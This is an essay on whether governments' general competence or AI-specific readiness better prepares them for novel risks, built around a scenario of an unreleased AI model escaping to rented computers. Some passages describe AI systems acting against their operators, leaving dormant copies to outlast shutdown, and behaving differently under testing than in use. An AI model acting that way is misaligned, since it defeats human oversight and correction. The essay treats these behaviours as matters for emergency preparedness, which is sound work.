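# Does general institutional competence help with unprecedented technological risks?

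## The question and its terms

General institutional competence is the ability of governments and other large organisations to decide and act well on many kinds of problem. People who want to protect the long-term future disagree about how much it helps against dangers from new technologies, especially advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some would put money and talent into improving institutions across the board, through more capable states, better forecasts and better deliberation. Others reply that a new danger requires its own knowledge and tools, which a well-run ministry won't necessarily have. Nobody has tested this directly.

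Suppose a government learns that an unreleased AI model is running on rented computers outside its developer's control. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use a case like this to ask who would detect the event, which agency would be responsible for handling it, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

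Much of the response needs no knowledge of AI. Any capable government can call its agencies together, decide who leads and inform the public. Many states have permanent arrangements for this. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 provides a national framework for crisis response, although the UK Government (2026) has called for views on an upcoming review of it. China has had a single emergency framework, "One Plan, Three Systems", since the early 2000s. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework assigns responsibilities and lets officials mobilise resources quickly, and the accompanying law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The same phases apply to both floods and epidemics.

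Other tasks require specific knowledge in advance. Officials must first recognise the event as a possible loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) doubts that such an event would arrive overnight with obvious signs such as a blackout. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which model abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The danger is also hard to judge because a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

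To act, the government must then know which firms can shut the model down and which law lets it order them to. The developer may be unable to, and the company renting out the computers may not know what is running on them. The government must also know when the incident is over. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that an AI system working against its operators could leave dormant copies on other devices, so restoring service too early could restart the incident. An official whose experience is with floods would have no reason to look for such copies.

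Which tasks fall into each set depends on the time available. Mengesha and colleagues call an ability "deployable" if a generically competent government could field it within the timescale of the crisis, without specific preparation. A good civil service might work out the law on cloud computing in six months, but that would be too late for an emergency that unfolds overnight. Even a task as general as choosing a lead agency may need preparation. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government settle agencies' responsibilities in advance, since an AI emergency could cut across departments.

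### Competence, readiness and transfer

General competence is an institution's ability to decide and act well whatever the problem is. Moss, Clayton and Green, who tried to define improving institutional decision-making as a field of work, adopt a list of six components of a good decision: framing the choice, defining goals and values, generating options, gathering information, reasoning soundly and committing to action. The list would apply equally well to a hospital board or a defence ministry. Moss, Clayton and Green are most concerned with institutions that allocate very large sums or set rules and norms for many people, including foundations and powerful companies as well as governments.

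Specific readiness means the knowledge, staff, legal powers and tools that an institution has prepared for one particular danger. An example is Britain's War Book of 1939, a manual of the steps departments were to take when war came. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have designed or executed it without existing emergency powers and a continuous series of War Books going back to 1911. For AI, Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, auditors who work inside AI companies, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. A government could be excellent at running schools and collecting taxes and have none of these preparations.

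Competence transfers when skill at handling familiar problems helps an institution handle an unfamiliar one. Everyone agrees that some competence transfers, but they disagree about how much transfers to a novel risk, meaning a danger from a technology with no earlier case similar enough to learn from directly.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an early reason for doubt. The paper concerns dangers that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom observed that people learned to live with epidemics, car accidents and earthquakes by trial and error, a method that fails when the first error leaves no chance to try again. He therefore warned that societies "cannot necessarily rely on the institutions" that grew out of managing other hazards. The qualifier "necessarily" makes this a reason not to assume that institutional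 competence transfers to existential risks, which is weaker than evidence that it does not.

Novelty also comes in degrees and is separate from severity. Bostrom notes that small asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a large one, whereas most of the gravest risks have no precedent. A new technology may cause harm that people survive and still leave officials with no past cases to guide them.

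### State capacity, forecasting and deliberation

"Competence" is too loose a word to measure, so the debate usually focuses on three components. One is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides: to tax, staff, inform, enforce and deliver. Even a rich, scientifically advanced country can lack this capacity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States went without reliable rapid tests for much longer than similar countries did, according to *Improving decision making in key institutions* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. 80,000 Hours asks where the bottleneck lay and whether better emergency procedures would have removed it.

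Forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on future events and checking them against what happens. A typical question is whether a given war will end within the year. Such questions have a deadline and a clear answer, so forecasters can build up a track record. 80,000 Hours thinks better forecasting would be useful almost everywhere, but adds that most progress so far has been on well-defined questions about the near future. No one has yet shown that forecasters can reliably do much better than chance on vaguer questions, or on events more than a few years away.

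Deliberation is the process by which a group reasons its way to a judgement. A common form is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. An organiser questions the group's members over several rounds and uses their answers to help them move towards agreement. A water company might use it to decide which of its dams to repair first. This kind of structure is meant to keep members from following whoever spoke first.

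Each component would affect the night of the rented computers differently. Forecasts made years earlier might have persuaded a ministry to prepare. Deliberation affects whether the people in the room weigh an engineer's doubts properly or talk over them, and state capacity determines whether a shutdown order reaches a data centre and takes effect. A government may have one without the others, which is a reason to be wary of treating evidence about forecasting, for example, as evidence about competence as a whole.

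### Broad and targeted interventions

People who choose where to spend money or a career usually meet this question as a choice between broad and targeted interventions. A broad intervention is meant to help the future through many paths that nobody can list in advance, while a targeted (or narrow) one is meant to help through one identified path, such as reducing a specific risk. The philosopher Nick Beckstead introduced the distinction. In a 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as working on specific pivotal challenges or improving humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

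The word "broad" has had several meanings since. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, listed half a dozen, including the length of the chain from action to benefit, the number of chains, and the range of possible futures in which a chain would still work. Commenting on Wiblin's post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave two of these separate names. He called an intervention direct or indirect according to the number of causal steps between it and its effect, and narrow or broad according to the number of causal paths. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, illustrates both dimensions with two examples. Handing out bed nets against malaria saves lives in one way and in a few steps: distribution, installation, and protection. Promoting peace could lower the risk of a global catastrophe in many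 ways, each through a long sequence of events.

Some invented numbers illustrate why the two dimensions matter. If a plan needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the plan succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With three such plans, independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt was most suspicious of interventions that are both indirect and narrow, where a single mistake anywhere makes the whole plan fail.

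Independence is a large assumption, though. Wiblin observed that most real plans pass through a bottleneck. For example, a campaign to change education policy may have many good effects, but only after the law changes. Better institutions would help with a novel technological risk along many paths, but all of them depend on transfer. If the chance of useful transfer is one in four, the chance of success through these paths cannot exceed one in four, however many there are. Wiblin also warned that people who favour such plans tend to ignore whether the final outcome is good or bad. If better forecasting turned out to be harmful, every path that runs through it would be harmful too. The same worry applies to value-neutral improvement, which makes an institution better at reaching its goals, whatever they are.

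"Broad" and "targeted" describe what a reformer does, so they do not correspond exactly to "general competence" and "specific readiness", which describe what an institution has. Forecasting AI development falls between broad and targeted work, as do corporate governance rules that help companies building dangerous technology to cooperate. 80,000 Hours counts such rules as a way to improve decision-making and also as possibly one of the best direct ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

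Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most in expectation is to do what is best for the path of humanity's future as a whole. He reasons that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He adds that some actions available now could be expected to shift the path of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small. Someone who accepts this argument will care a great deal about even a modest difference in how well the two kinds of intervention work.

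The argument leaves open which kind works better. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments support only a minimal version of longtermism. They contrast this with an expansive version, on which there are many ways to improve the far future. If the expansive version is right, ordinary institutional reform is more likely to be one of them. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion.

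The same choice also arises over shorter time horizons. The UK Government's *Resilience Action Plan* states that "It is impossible to prepare for every risk", and any government must divide its money between preparing for specific dangers and strengthening the state in general. The case for broad work rests largely on its usefulness across many problems, though it is harder to aim at any one of them.

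### Three claims

Participants in this debate often run together three claims that need separate support.

One view is that general competence is enough. On the night in question, a government with able staff and sound procedures would find the right experts, locate the firm involved and read the law in time. A subtler version holds that a competent government would have seen the danger coming and prepared for it specifically years before. The first version depends on how quickly governments can learn in a crisis. The second could be true even if they learn slowly, but it needs evidence that well-run governments prepare earlier for dangers they have not yet met.

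Another claim is that general competence is necessary but not enough. On this view, even a perfect plan for AI emergencies is of little use to a state that cannot enforce an order, and an efficient state without such a plan will quickly do the wrong thing. A reformer who believes this should want both competence and a plan, and should spend on whichever is scarcer.

The last claim, which concerns the order of work, is that general competence adds little until specific readiness exists. Where nobody can recognise the event or lawfully stop the model, a better-run cabinet office changes almost nothing, so the first money should go to technical staff and legal powers. Mengesha and colleagues come close to this when they write that a government with only some of the abilities it needs "may effectively hold nothing". Their evidence is thin so far, since it comes from a pilot covering 13 of 65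 abilities, which the research team itself rated.

It is consistent to believe both that competence is necessary and that readiness should come first. If success depends on competence multiplied by readiness, both are necessary, and a government with plenty of competence but no readiness gains nothing from more competence. But readiness can also deserve priority when competence is not necessary. For example, a small expert agency with a direct legal power to cut off computing might do its job inside a badly run state. The evidence on countries, past crises, forecasters, groups and plans needs checking against all three claims, since a finding that weakens one may not affect the others.

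### What would count as evidence of transfer

An ideal test would measure the general competence of many governments in advance, prepare a random half of them for a specific unfamiliar technological danger, and then expose them all to it. If general competence transfers to unfamiliar dangers, the more competent governments in the unprepared half would cope better than the less competent ones. Comparing the two halves would show how much preparation adds and whether it adds more where competence is high.

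Nobody can test this question by experiment, because a danger stops being novel once the first few governments have faced it, and the worst cases would leave no one to compare. Outside experiments, general competence and specialist readiness tend to occur together, because states that can afford good administrators can also afford specialists. When such a state does well, it is hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

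The remaining evidence is indirect. Comparisons between countries examine real governments and outcomes, but mostly cover familiar kinds of shocks. Histories of officials facing something new come closer to the kind of risk in question, but they cover few cases and are written with hindsight. Forecasting tournaments and group experiments offer control and large samples, but are limited to questions that researchers can score before the study ends.

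Planning studies and exercises address the right kind of danger but lack a real outcome. Mengesha and colleagues concede that where a state has never acted, any rating of what would work is an informed guess. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one AI crisis scenario four times with a simulated committee of the US National Security Council, whose members had to recommend a response. Such an exercise can show what people in those positions would advise, but not whether their advice would work, because it involves no real AI system.

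## Arguments that general competence is the better preparation

The oldest argument for broad work starts from how badly people foresee technology. In 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and whether anyone now can foresee the technology of the next century. The EA Forum's entry on broad and narrow interventions quotes his remark as an early version of a point that several writers made again around 2013. If people can't identify the dangers of the next century, they can't prepare for them one by one, but they can still leave their successors better able to deal with whatever comes.

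### The argument from ignorance

Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate over long distances as well as possible. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless because this reader knows almost nothing about how such a device might work. Beckstead thinks the reader would do more good by becoming a teacher or fighting political and religious threats to science, and leaving the invention to people who know more.

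Beckstead wrote the story for another purpose, in a discussion of whether tiny chances of infinitely good outcomes should govern what people do. He says it works only if later people want the thing, they are far better at producing it, and there is no very effective way to work on it directly now.

The conditions are harder to meet for a danger than for the telephone. People who face a dangerous technology will want to survive it, but they will be better placed to do so only if they come to understand it before it harms them. If inventors had needed another fifty years to develop the telephone, people would only have had to rely on letters for longer. The two sides dispute whether direct work on a danger such as advanced AI can already be effective.

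Elsewhere in the same thesis, Beckstead treats reducing existential risks differently from other ways of improving the future. He thinks it reasonable to ask which specific risks are largest and how best to reduce them. He finds this work attractive partly because people can do it with little idea of what the far future holds. For smaller improvements in humanity's path, he recommends indirect means, such as better education, science and political systems, because there are too many possible improvements to guess at. He therefore does not apply his argument from ignorance, the best known of its kind, to every danger.

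Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory and little of modern economics, physics or biology. The altruist would almost certainly have misjudged which concrete issue would matter most centuries later, but might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions for mutually beneficial compromise would matter. Tomasik doubts that people today could do much better at naming a concrete area "more than a few decades out", though he grants that anyone who could do so with decent precision would have great leverage. His argument is therefore much weaker against work on a danger that may arrive within ten years.

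The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom the EA Forum entry also quotes, imagines an Englishman in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more good by working, investing or making discoveries, since the wealth and science that followed led to vaccines and space programmes. His mistake is worse than designing a bad telephone, because he has prepared for a danger that does not exist.

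All these stories are thought experiments by people who knew how history turned out. Nobody has compared what broad and narrow altruists of 1500 or 1800 actually achieved. The writers also disagree about which broad work to do. Branwen favours economic growth and scientific discovery, while Tomasik leaves both technology and growth off his list because people dispute whether faster technology is good. Only Tomasik names institutions, and he means ones that help people compromise, which is narrower than general competence. Ignorance of the future is a reason to avoid narrow bets, but it does not by itself show that competent government is the best alternative.

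### Ord's replies

The philosopher Toby Ord answered the argument from ignorance in *The Precipice* (2020). According to the EA Forum entry's summary of his argument, most of the existential risk humanity now faces comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Altruists in 1500 and 1800 had no such technologies to work on, so their poor prospects with narrow work are a bad guide to ours.

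Ord's essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* explains why narrow work of this kind does not require foresight over centuries. An existential catastrophe could happen in our time and would rule out any later recovery, but people could prevent it by acting together. Someone can therefore affect everything that comes later by working on an event in the near future. A person working on engineered pandemics may need to see only twenty years ahead, compared with almost four centuries for Beckstead's reader.

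Smart's question still applies to dangers that nobody has identified yet. Well-informed people in 1930 could have listed the gravest threats to civilisation and left out nuclear weapons, which arrived fifteen years later. Ord's reply is a good argument for preparing against AI or engineered pandemics, which people can already describe, but it does not help with threats nobody has foreseen.

Beckstead himself moved towards targeted work. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, an interview by Wiblin (2017), he said he had once been waiting for a "secret argument", known to better-informed people, that AI was less important than it seemed, but he largely never heard one. He thinks the choice should depend on how a person sees the future. People should do broad work if they think the future is all unknown unknowns and nobody can plan more than five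 or ten years ahead for technologies that do not yet exist, but they have more reason to do targeted work if they think some possibilities can reasonably be anticipated and prepared for. Beckstead had come to hold the latter view as he watched the debates play out. His experience is modest evidence, since an argument can survive for years among people who already find it interesting.

In his other reply, Ord points out that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, so even people who disagree about the merits of the two should put the next pound into narrow work, where so little has been done. Beckstead gave Wiblin a similar reason, that everyone who wants their company to succeed is already working for economic growth.

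How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney discuss a model in which returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending buys the same improvement. The next pound is then worth k/x, where x is the amount already spent and k measures how promising the field is. A field that has received 10,000 times as much money as another must therefore be 10,000 times as promising for its next pound to do as much good. They consider the case for the model far from conclusive.

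A single total for broad work also hides large differences within it. 80,000 Hours guesses that only about 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the improvements to decision-making that it finds most exciting, though many more work on better decisions in general. Greaves and Tarsney regard long-term forecasting as quite neglected, and many health systems in developing countries as dramatically short of resources. They cite a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of the value of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum standard in the International Health Regulations, which more than half of countries did not meet. On most of the extinction-risk estimates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie surveyed, this would save more expected lives per dollar than malaria nets, even counting only its effect on the risk of extinction from pandemics. Such health systems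 would help against new diseases, but would do nothing to stop an AI model.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates how ignorance and crowding combine. Suppose one dangerous technology will arrive, but nobody is sure which. A unit of general work adds 2 percentage points to the chance that society copes with whichever one arrives. A unit of specific work adds 10 points if the technology it targets arrives, and nothing otherwise.

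If the probability of that threat is p, specific work adds 10p points on average, compared with 2 for general work. General work therefore adds more when p is below 20%. At 10%, for example, specific work adds an average of 1 point, half as much as general work.

If so many people already do general work that another unit adds only 0.2 points, the break-even probability falls to 2%. If the threat's probability is still 10%, another unit of specific work does five times as much good as another unit of general work. Two people who agree on how likely the threat is and how well specific preparation works can therefore still choose differently if only one thinks general work is crowded.

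Early specific work may also prepare for the wrong form of the danger. If half of it is wasted, a unit adds 5 points instead of 10, and the break-even probabilities double to 40% and 4%. A planner can use the calculation without knowing p exactly, which matters because anyone persuaded by Smart will object that nobody knows p. With a break-even of 2%, the planner only has to judge whether the threat is more or less likely than that.

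The calculation also assumes that the effects of the two kinds of work can be added together. If success instead depends on competence multiplied by readiness, neither percentage applies.

### Resilience and second tries

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for general capacity in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Many feared dangers never arrive, or arrive in a different form, so a society that guards against all of them wastes resources. It also loses the benefits of the technologies it blocks, some of which would have made it safer.

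Resilience depends on resources that people can turn to many uses, such as wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations. Emergency planners use similar reasoning in all-hazards planning, which focuses on the tasks that most disasters share. Wildavsky thought that societies become safer mainly by trial and error, and that demanding trials without errors prevents them from learning. He thought anticipation made sense where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

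This approach is weakest against the kind of harm Bostrom warned about, which allows no second try. A defender of Wildavsky can answer that anticipation also fails if nobody guesses the danger, but resilience helps only if society can still recover afterward. Against irreversible harm, general capacity has to help beforehand, for instance by enabling officials to learn from smaller accidents of the same kind, if any occur.

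Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the idea of resilience to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed society over decades as firms and institutions learned to use it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to notice and correct harms. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help society cope with unexpected developments over policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think restricting AI in this way would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

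Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on whether the danger comes from adoption. When hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, officials have more time to deal with the harms that adoption causes. Officials get no extra time if the danger comes from a model that nobody has adopted, such as the unreleased one on the rented computers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a sudden catastrophe is likely, and their argument will be less persuasive to readers who disagree.

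Their proposals are also less general than the word "resilience" suggests. They want governments to protect democratic institutions, build technical expertise in AI, and collect reports of AI incidents, among other measures. The last two prepare a government for one particular technology. Much of what they recommend would count here as specific readiness, though it would help with many different AI harms.

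### General work early, specific work late

Some people who favour general work think it is better only for a time. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work on a risk does the most good. People working long before a danger arrives cannot see its details, so they may solve the wrong problem. Ord called this nearsightedness, and it is a reason to leave direct work until the danger is closer.

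Other kinds of work are more useful when started early. A field's direction is easier to change before it has settled, and people who acquire skills early can use them for longer. A small group that recruits and trains others can grow many times over before the danger arrives. Ord concluded that such work should come first and that direct work on the risk should take over as the danger becomes clearer.

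Cotton-Barratt added a qualification in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), arguing that people should give extra weight to the possibility that a danger comes early, because the first efforts on a problem usually achieve more than later ones. Only people working now can help with a danger that comes soon, whereas many more people will probably have worked on one that comes late, and they will know more about it. He suggested that people may be doing too little about scenarios in which AI arrives soon, even if those scenarios are relatively unlikely.

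If advanced AI is near, the timing argument favours specific work. A civil service reform that takes eight years to show results would come too late to help with a danger that arrives in five. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly about its own advice, saying that if transformative AI were imminent, it would make more sense to help experienced professionals move into the field, whereas a few decades would leave time to train younger people. A government with little time would likewise do better to borrow engineers from industry than to redesign how it recruits graduates.

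The timing argument is about where to direct additional effort, but a state that already has able administrators will still need them in a crisis. Some general improvements are also quick. For example, a cabinet can decide within weeks who chairs its emergency meetings.

AI may not be the last danger. Ord's reasoning still favours general work now to prepare for technologies that may appear in 2070 and that nobody can yet describe. The value of that work depends partly on how AI turns out. Beckstead told Wiblin that if society succeeds in developing very powerful AI, it would probably solve many of the other risks to its future. On that optimistic view, slow institutional reform would be less useful later in the century, and there would be more reason to concentrate on getting through the arrival of AI.

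### A qualified recommendation

80,000 Hours thinks work on institutional decision-making may be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it recommends this work less confidently than work in some other areas. Its main reservation is that people it has consulted disagree a lot about what to focus on within the field, which makes it doubt that the problem is as pressing as better-defined ones such as AI safety and nuclear risk.

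Another worry is that organisations struggle to adopt practices that take effort now and promise only abstract or distant benefits, and some of their staff have an interest in keeping things as they are. 80,000 Hours also asks why businesses have not already developed better forecasting methods, if these are as useful as their supporters believe. It answers that markets might supply some tools but are very unlikely to make governments consider future generations, and it thinks decision-making is most inadequate where the stakes are highest.

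The advice changes for someone who considers one problem much more urgent than the rest. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a person who thinks climate change is the most important problem and blames slow progress on a human bias towards near-term concerns. This person could study how to overcome the bias, but even a useful technique might be hard to apply in a way that reduces the impacts of climate change. Researching how to cut emissions or developing green technology would probably be better. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for cases where nobody can carry out a solution until decision-making improves.

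The exception matters for AI. Suppose a ministry has a good plan for shutting down a dangerous model, but its departments cannot agree on who should approve the order. Fixing that procedure would improve decision-making, and it would be the most direct way to make the plan work. A general programme to improve the ministry's meetings would achieve the same result more slowly.

### Unknown benefits and unknown harms

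An effort that works through many unknown paths may do harm through many of them. A person then cannot tell whether the effort's total effect will be good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

Tomasik illustrates the problem with seat belts. They prevent injuries, but the people they save will eat meat, which causes animals to suffer. Safer cars also encourage driving, which leads to more parking lots, and Tomasik thinks these may spare many wild animals short and painful lives. But more driving also warms the climate, which may cause political instability. Each added effect reverses the verdict, so someone who assumes the remaining effects cancel out will reach a conclusion that depends on where they stopped counting.

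A more competent government could likewise reduce or increase the risk. It may notice a dangerous technology sooner and regulate it better. It may also fund research more effectively, so that the technology arrives earlier, or alarm a rival state into speeding up its own programme. Wiblin raised a similar worry with Beckstead in 2017. He argued that tools that raise productivity also help people who do harm without meaning to, and thought that such activity might even be most of what people do. Beckstead replied that faster-growing societies tend to be more peaceful and more open to social progress, but conceded that history cannot settle how this affects the very long run.

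Anthony DiGiovanni takes the objection further in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025). By unawareness he means that people have not thought of many of the possible consequences of their actions, so they cannot assign probabilities to them. He argues that they therefore have no good basis for judging whether an action does more good than harm overall. Building the capacity of future people does not solve the problem, since the value of that capacity depends on how they use it and on side effects that nobody has imagined.

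What Greaves and Tarsney call the many levers argument for expansive longtermism adds to the difficulty. The long-run future depends at least slightly on many variables, including economic growth, population and the relative power of states, and nearly every choice affects one of them. Even eating a nutritious breakfast makes a person slightly more productive and so raises expected growth a little. The effects of such choices on the far future may be good or bad. If a breakfast can influence the far future in many ways, then the fact that institutional reform can too is no reason to single it out.

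Tomasik argues that broad work remains the best hope of having an expected value well above zero. He thinks that on many concrete issues an action is about as likely to do harm as good, so it is better to improve knowledge and institutions. *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* bases this view on two claims, that people cannot assume unknown effects cancel out and that they should instead choose actions with broadly positive effects across a wide range of scenarios. These claims are in tension, because people can check an action only against scenarios they have thought of, and the unknown effects lie in scenarios they have not thought of.

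A better reply is that general competence clearly lowers risk through some of the known paths. Greaves and Tarsney are unsure whether faster economic growth raises or lowers existential risk. They are more confident that better decision-making in powerful institutions would lower it, because those institutions would presumably act against the risk more vigorously and effectively. They add that better collective foresight could let people predict when powerful AI will arrive and who will build it. Because this reply relies on a few specific paths that people can examine, it is closer to the case for targeted work than to the argument from ignorance.

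Greaves and Tarsney are much less sure about attempts to improve institutions permanently. Talented people have been trying to do this for thousands of years, in competing directions, and an improvement, unlike extinction, is not guaranteed to last. Any estimate of the benefit therefore rests on very subjective probabilities. They suggest it may be wise to assume at first that a given choice has only a tiny effect on the long-term future, and to revise that assumption only slightly when the evidence is weak.

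Targeted work has unknown effects of its own. 80,000 Hours is uncertain whether studying the most advanced AI models to make them safer raises or lowers the overall risk. In the break-even example, suppose that general work has a 60% chance of adding 2 points and a 40% chance of taking 2 away, for an average gain of 0.4 points. If specific work has an 80% chance of adding 10 points when its threat arrives and a 20% chance of taking 10 away, its average gain is 6 points, and the break-even probability is about 7%. DiGiovanni would object that nobody has grounds for the 60% or the 80%, so the calculation cannot show which kind of work is better.

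## Arguments that new technologies demand more than general competence

Sceptics argue that a government can hold meetings, staff offices and enforce orders well and still fail against a new technology, because it does not understand the danger, moves too slowly or ignores the warnings it receives. Few of them deny that it needs these basic abilities. Some also argue that a more competent institution may simply get better at building the dangerous technology.

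### Judging unfamiliar claims

Suppose two engineers advise a minister about the model on the rented computers. One says the model can do little without its developer's own software, so there is time to trace it. The other thinks it could copy itself elsewhere within hours and wants the data centre switched off immediately. The minister follows standard advice on decision-making by hearing both fairly and asking for their reasons, but still cannot tell which of them is right.

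In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the most useful. Someone who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted.

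Most of the evidence that non-experts can use to judge experts is weaker when the risk is new. Nobody has a long record of recovering AI systems that have escaped their operators' control. Specialists disagree about which warning signs matter, and many of the best informed work for companies that sell the technology. A minister can still watch two engineers argue and notice if one keeps avoiding the other's objections, but a fluent speaker can win the argument and still be wrong.

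Research on companies suggests that hiring outside advisers does not fully make up for a lack of in-house expertise. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge depends on what it already knows about related subjects. Firms therefore do their own research partly so that they can learn from other people's. Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on American manufacturers, so it applies only by analogy to a ministry facing a new technological risk. If the analogy holds, the ministry needs some technical staff of its own before consultants are much use.

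Defenders of general competence reply that good institutions know how to hire and consult experts. No minister understands vaccines, bridges and interest rates, yet well-run governments make tolerable decisions about all three. They can check specialists whose work they can't follow by asking for predictions about next month, paying two rival teams to assess the same claim, or having a university department vet job candidates. Recruiting an engineer within weeks at a competitive salary is also a general administrative skill, even if the engineer's knowledge is specific.

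This reply is persuasive if the government starts early, but much less so once a crisis has begun, when there is no time to recruit staff or compare rival reports. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm which stays out of a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it knows too little to recognise what it is missing. A ministry with excellent recruitment but no interest in AI could be in the same position. The reply therefore supports the view that competence leads to readiness over several years, if someone in government decides the subject deserves attention.

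### Krakovna's comparison with COVID-19

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna (2020) draws on the pandemic to consider whether governments use the years they have. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to far more capable than people. Krakovna uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

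Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy takes more than two decades to double. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than anything governments have experienced.

Krakovna expected a slow takeoff to let institutions learn from problems with weaker AI systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the danger was serious. She argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

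Governments had some experience from SARS, an earlier coronavirus outbreak, but its lessons did not apply well to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years. Western countries then had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to respond in time had to act before there was general agreement and risk seeming to overreact.

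Many governments failed to apply the lessons of SARS to COVID-19, even though the two viruses are closely related and SARS was a much better guide to COVID-19 than any past case is likely to be to advanced AI. Death rates differed widely between countries, however, so the failure was not universal.

Krakovna also sees value in general competence. She writes that success in a slow takeoff depends on institutional competence and large-scale coordination, and that unless institutions become more competent than they are now, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Some of the failures she lists, such as the missing masks and tests, reflect a lack of preparation for a particular danger. Others, such as reluctance to act before everyone agrees, would hamper a government's response to almost any danger.

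According to a later comment under the post, governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus. But Britain had delayed a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", and both Britain and Canada banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. Practice seems to have helped a little against a danger very similar to the last one.

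### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Krakovna that he expected a slow takeoff to bring fewer surprises than the pandemic. COVID-19 disrupted supply chains and forced governments to work out the details of lockdowns, but he thought the underlying causes of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend) would stay much the same as systems became more powerful.

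Shah also expected governments to have more time. Most institutions took about two months to act on the virus, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a pandemic but would be quick enough for a danger that develops over years. People can also choose not to deploy a dangerous AI system, whereas they have no such choice about whether new diseases appear. AI policy can therefore concentrate on prevention, by learning from the failures of weak systems before anyone builds strong ones.

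Other readers objected that governments had also failed at problems they already knew about, and Shah conceded that surprises do not explain the poor response. He also acknowledged that a danger that grows over years might never create the sense of crisis that finally moved governments to act in March 2020. Krakovna replied to his point about prevention that people can make pandemics less likely, for instance by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory security.

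The most important difference Shah raises is time. If the danger builds over several years, a two-month delay hardly matters. But governments also had years to prepare for a pandemic before 2020, and Krakovna considers that period the better comparison. She likens their response once the virus appeared to a takeoff lasting months, and their general readiness beforehand to a takeoff lasting years. On this reading, Shah is right that there would be time, but governments' record gives little reason to expect them to use it.

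Officials would also have other problems to deal with. The EA Forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that in a slow takeoff, AI would transform the economy, technology and probably society well before it exceeded human abilities. A cabinet occupied with mass unemployment, for example, might pay little attention to engineers warning about next year's models. The post still rates a slow takeoff as more likely to end well than a fast one, though not clearly safer in every respect.

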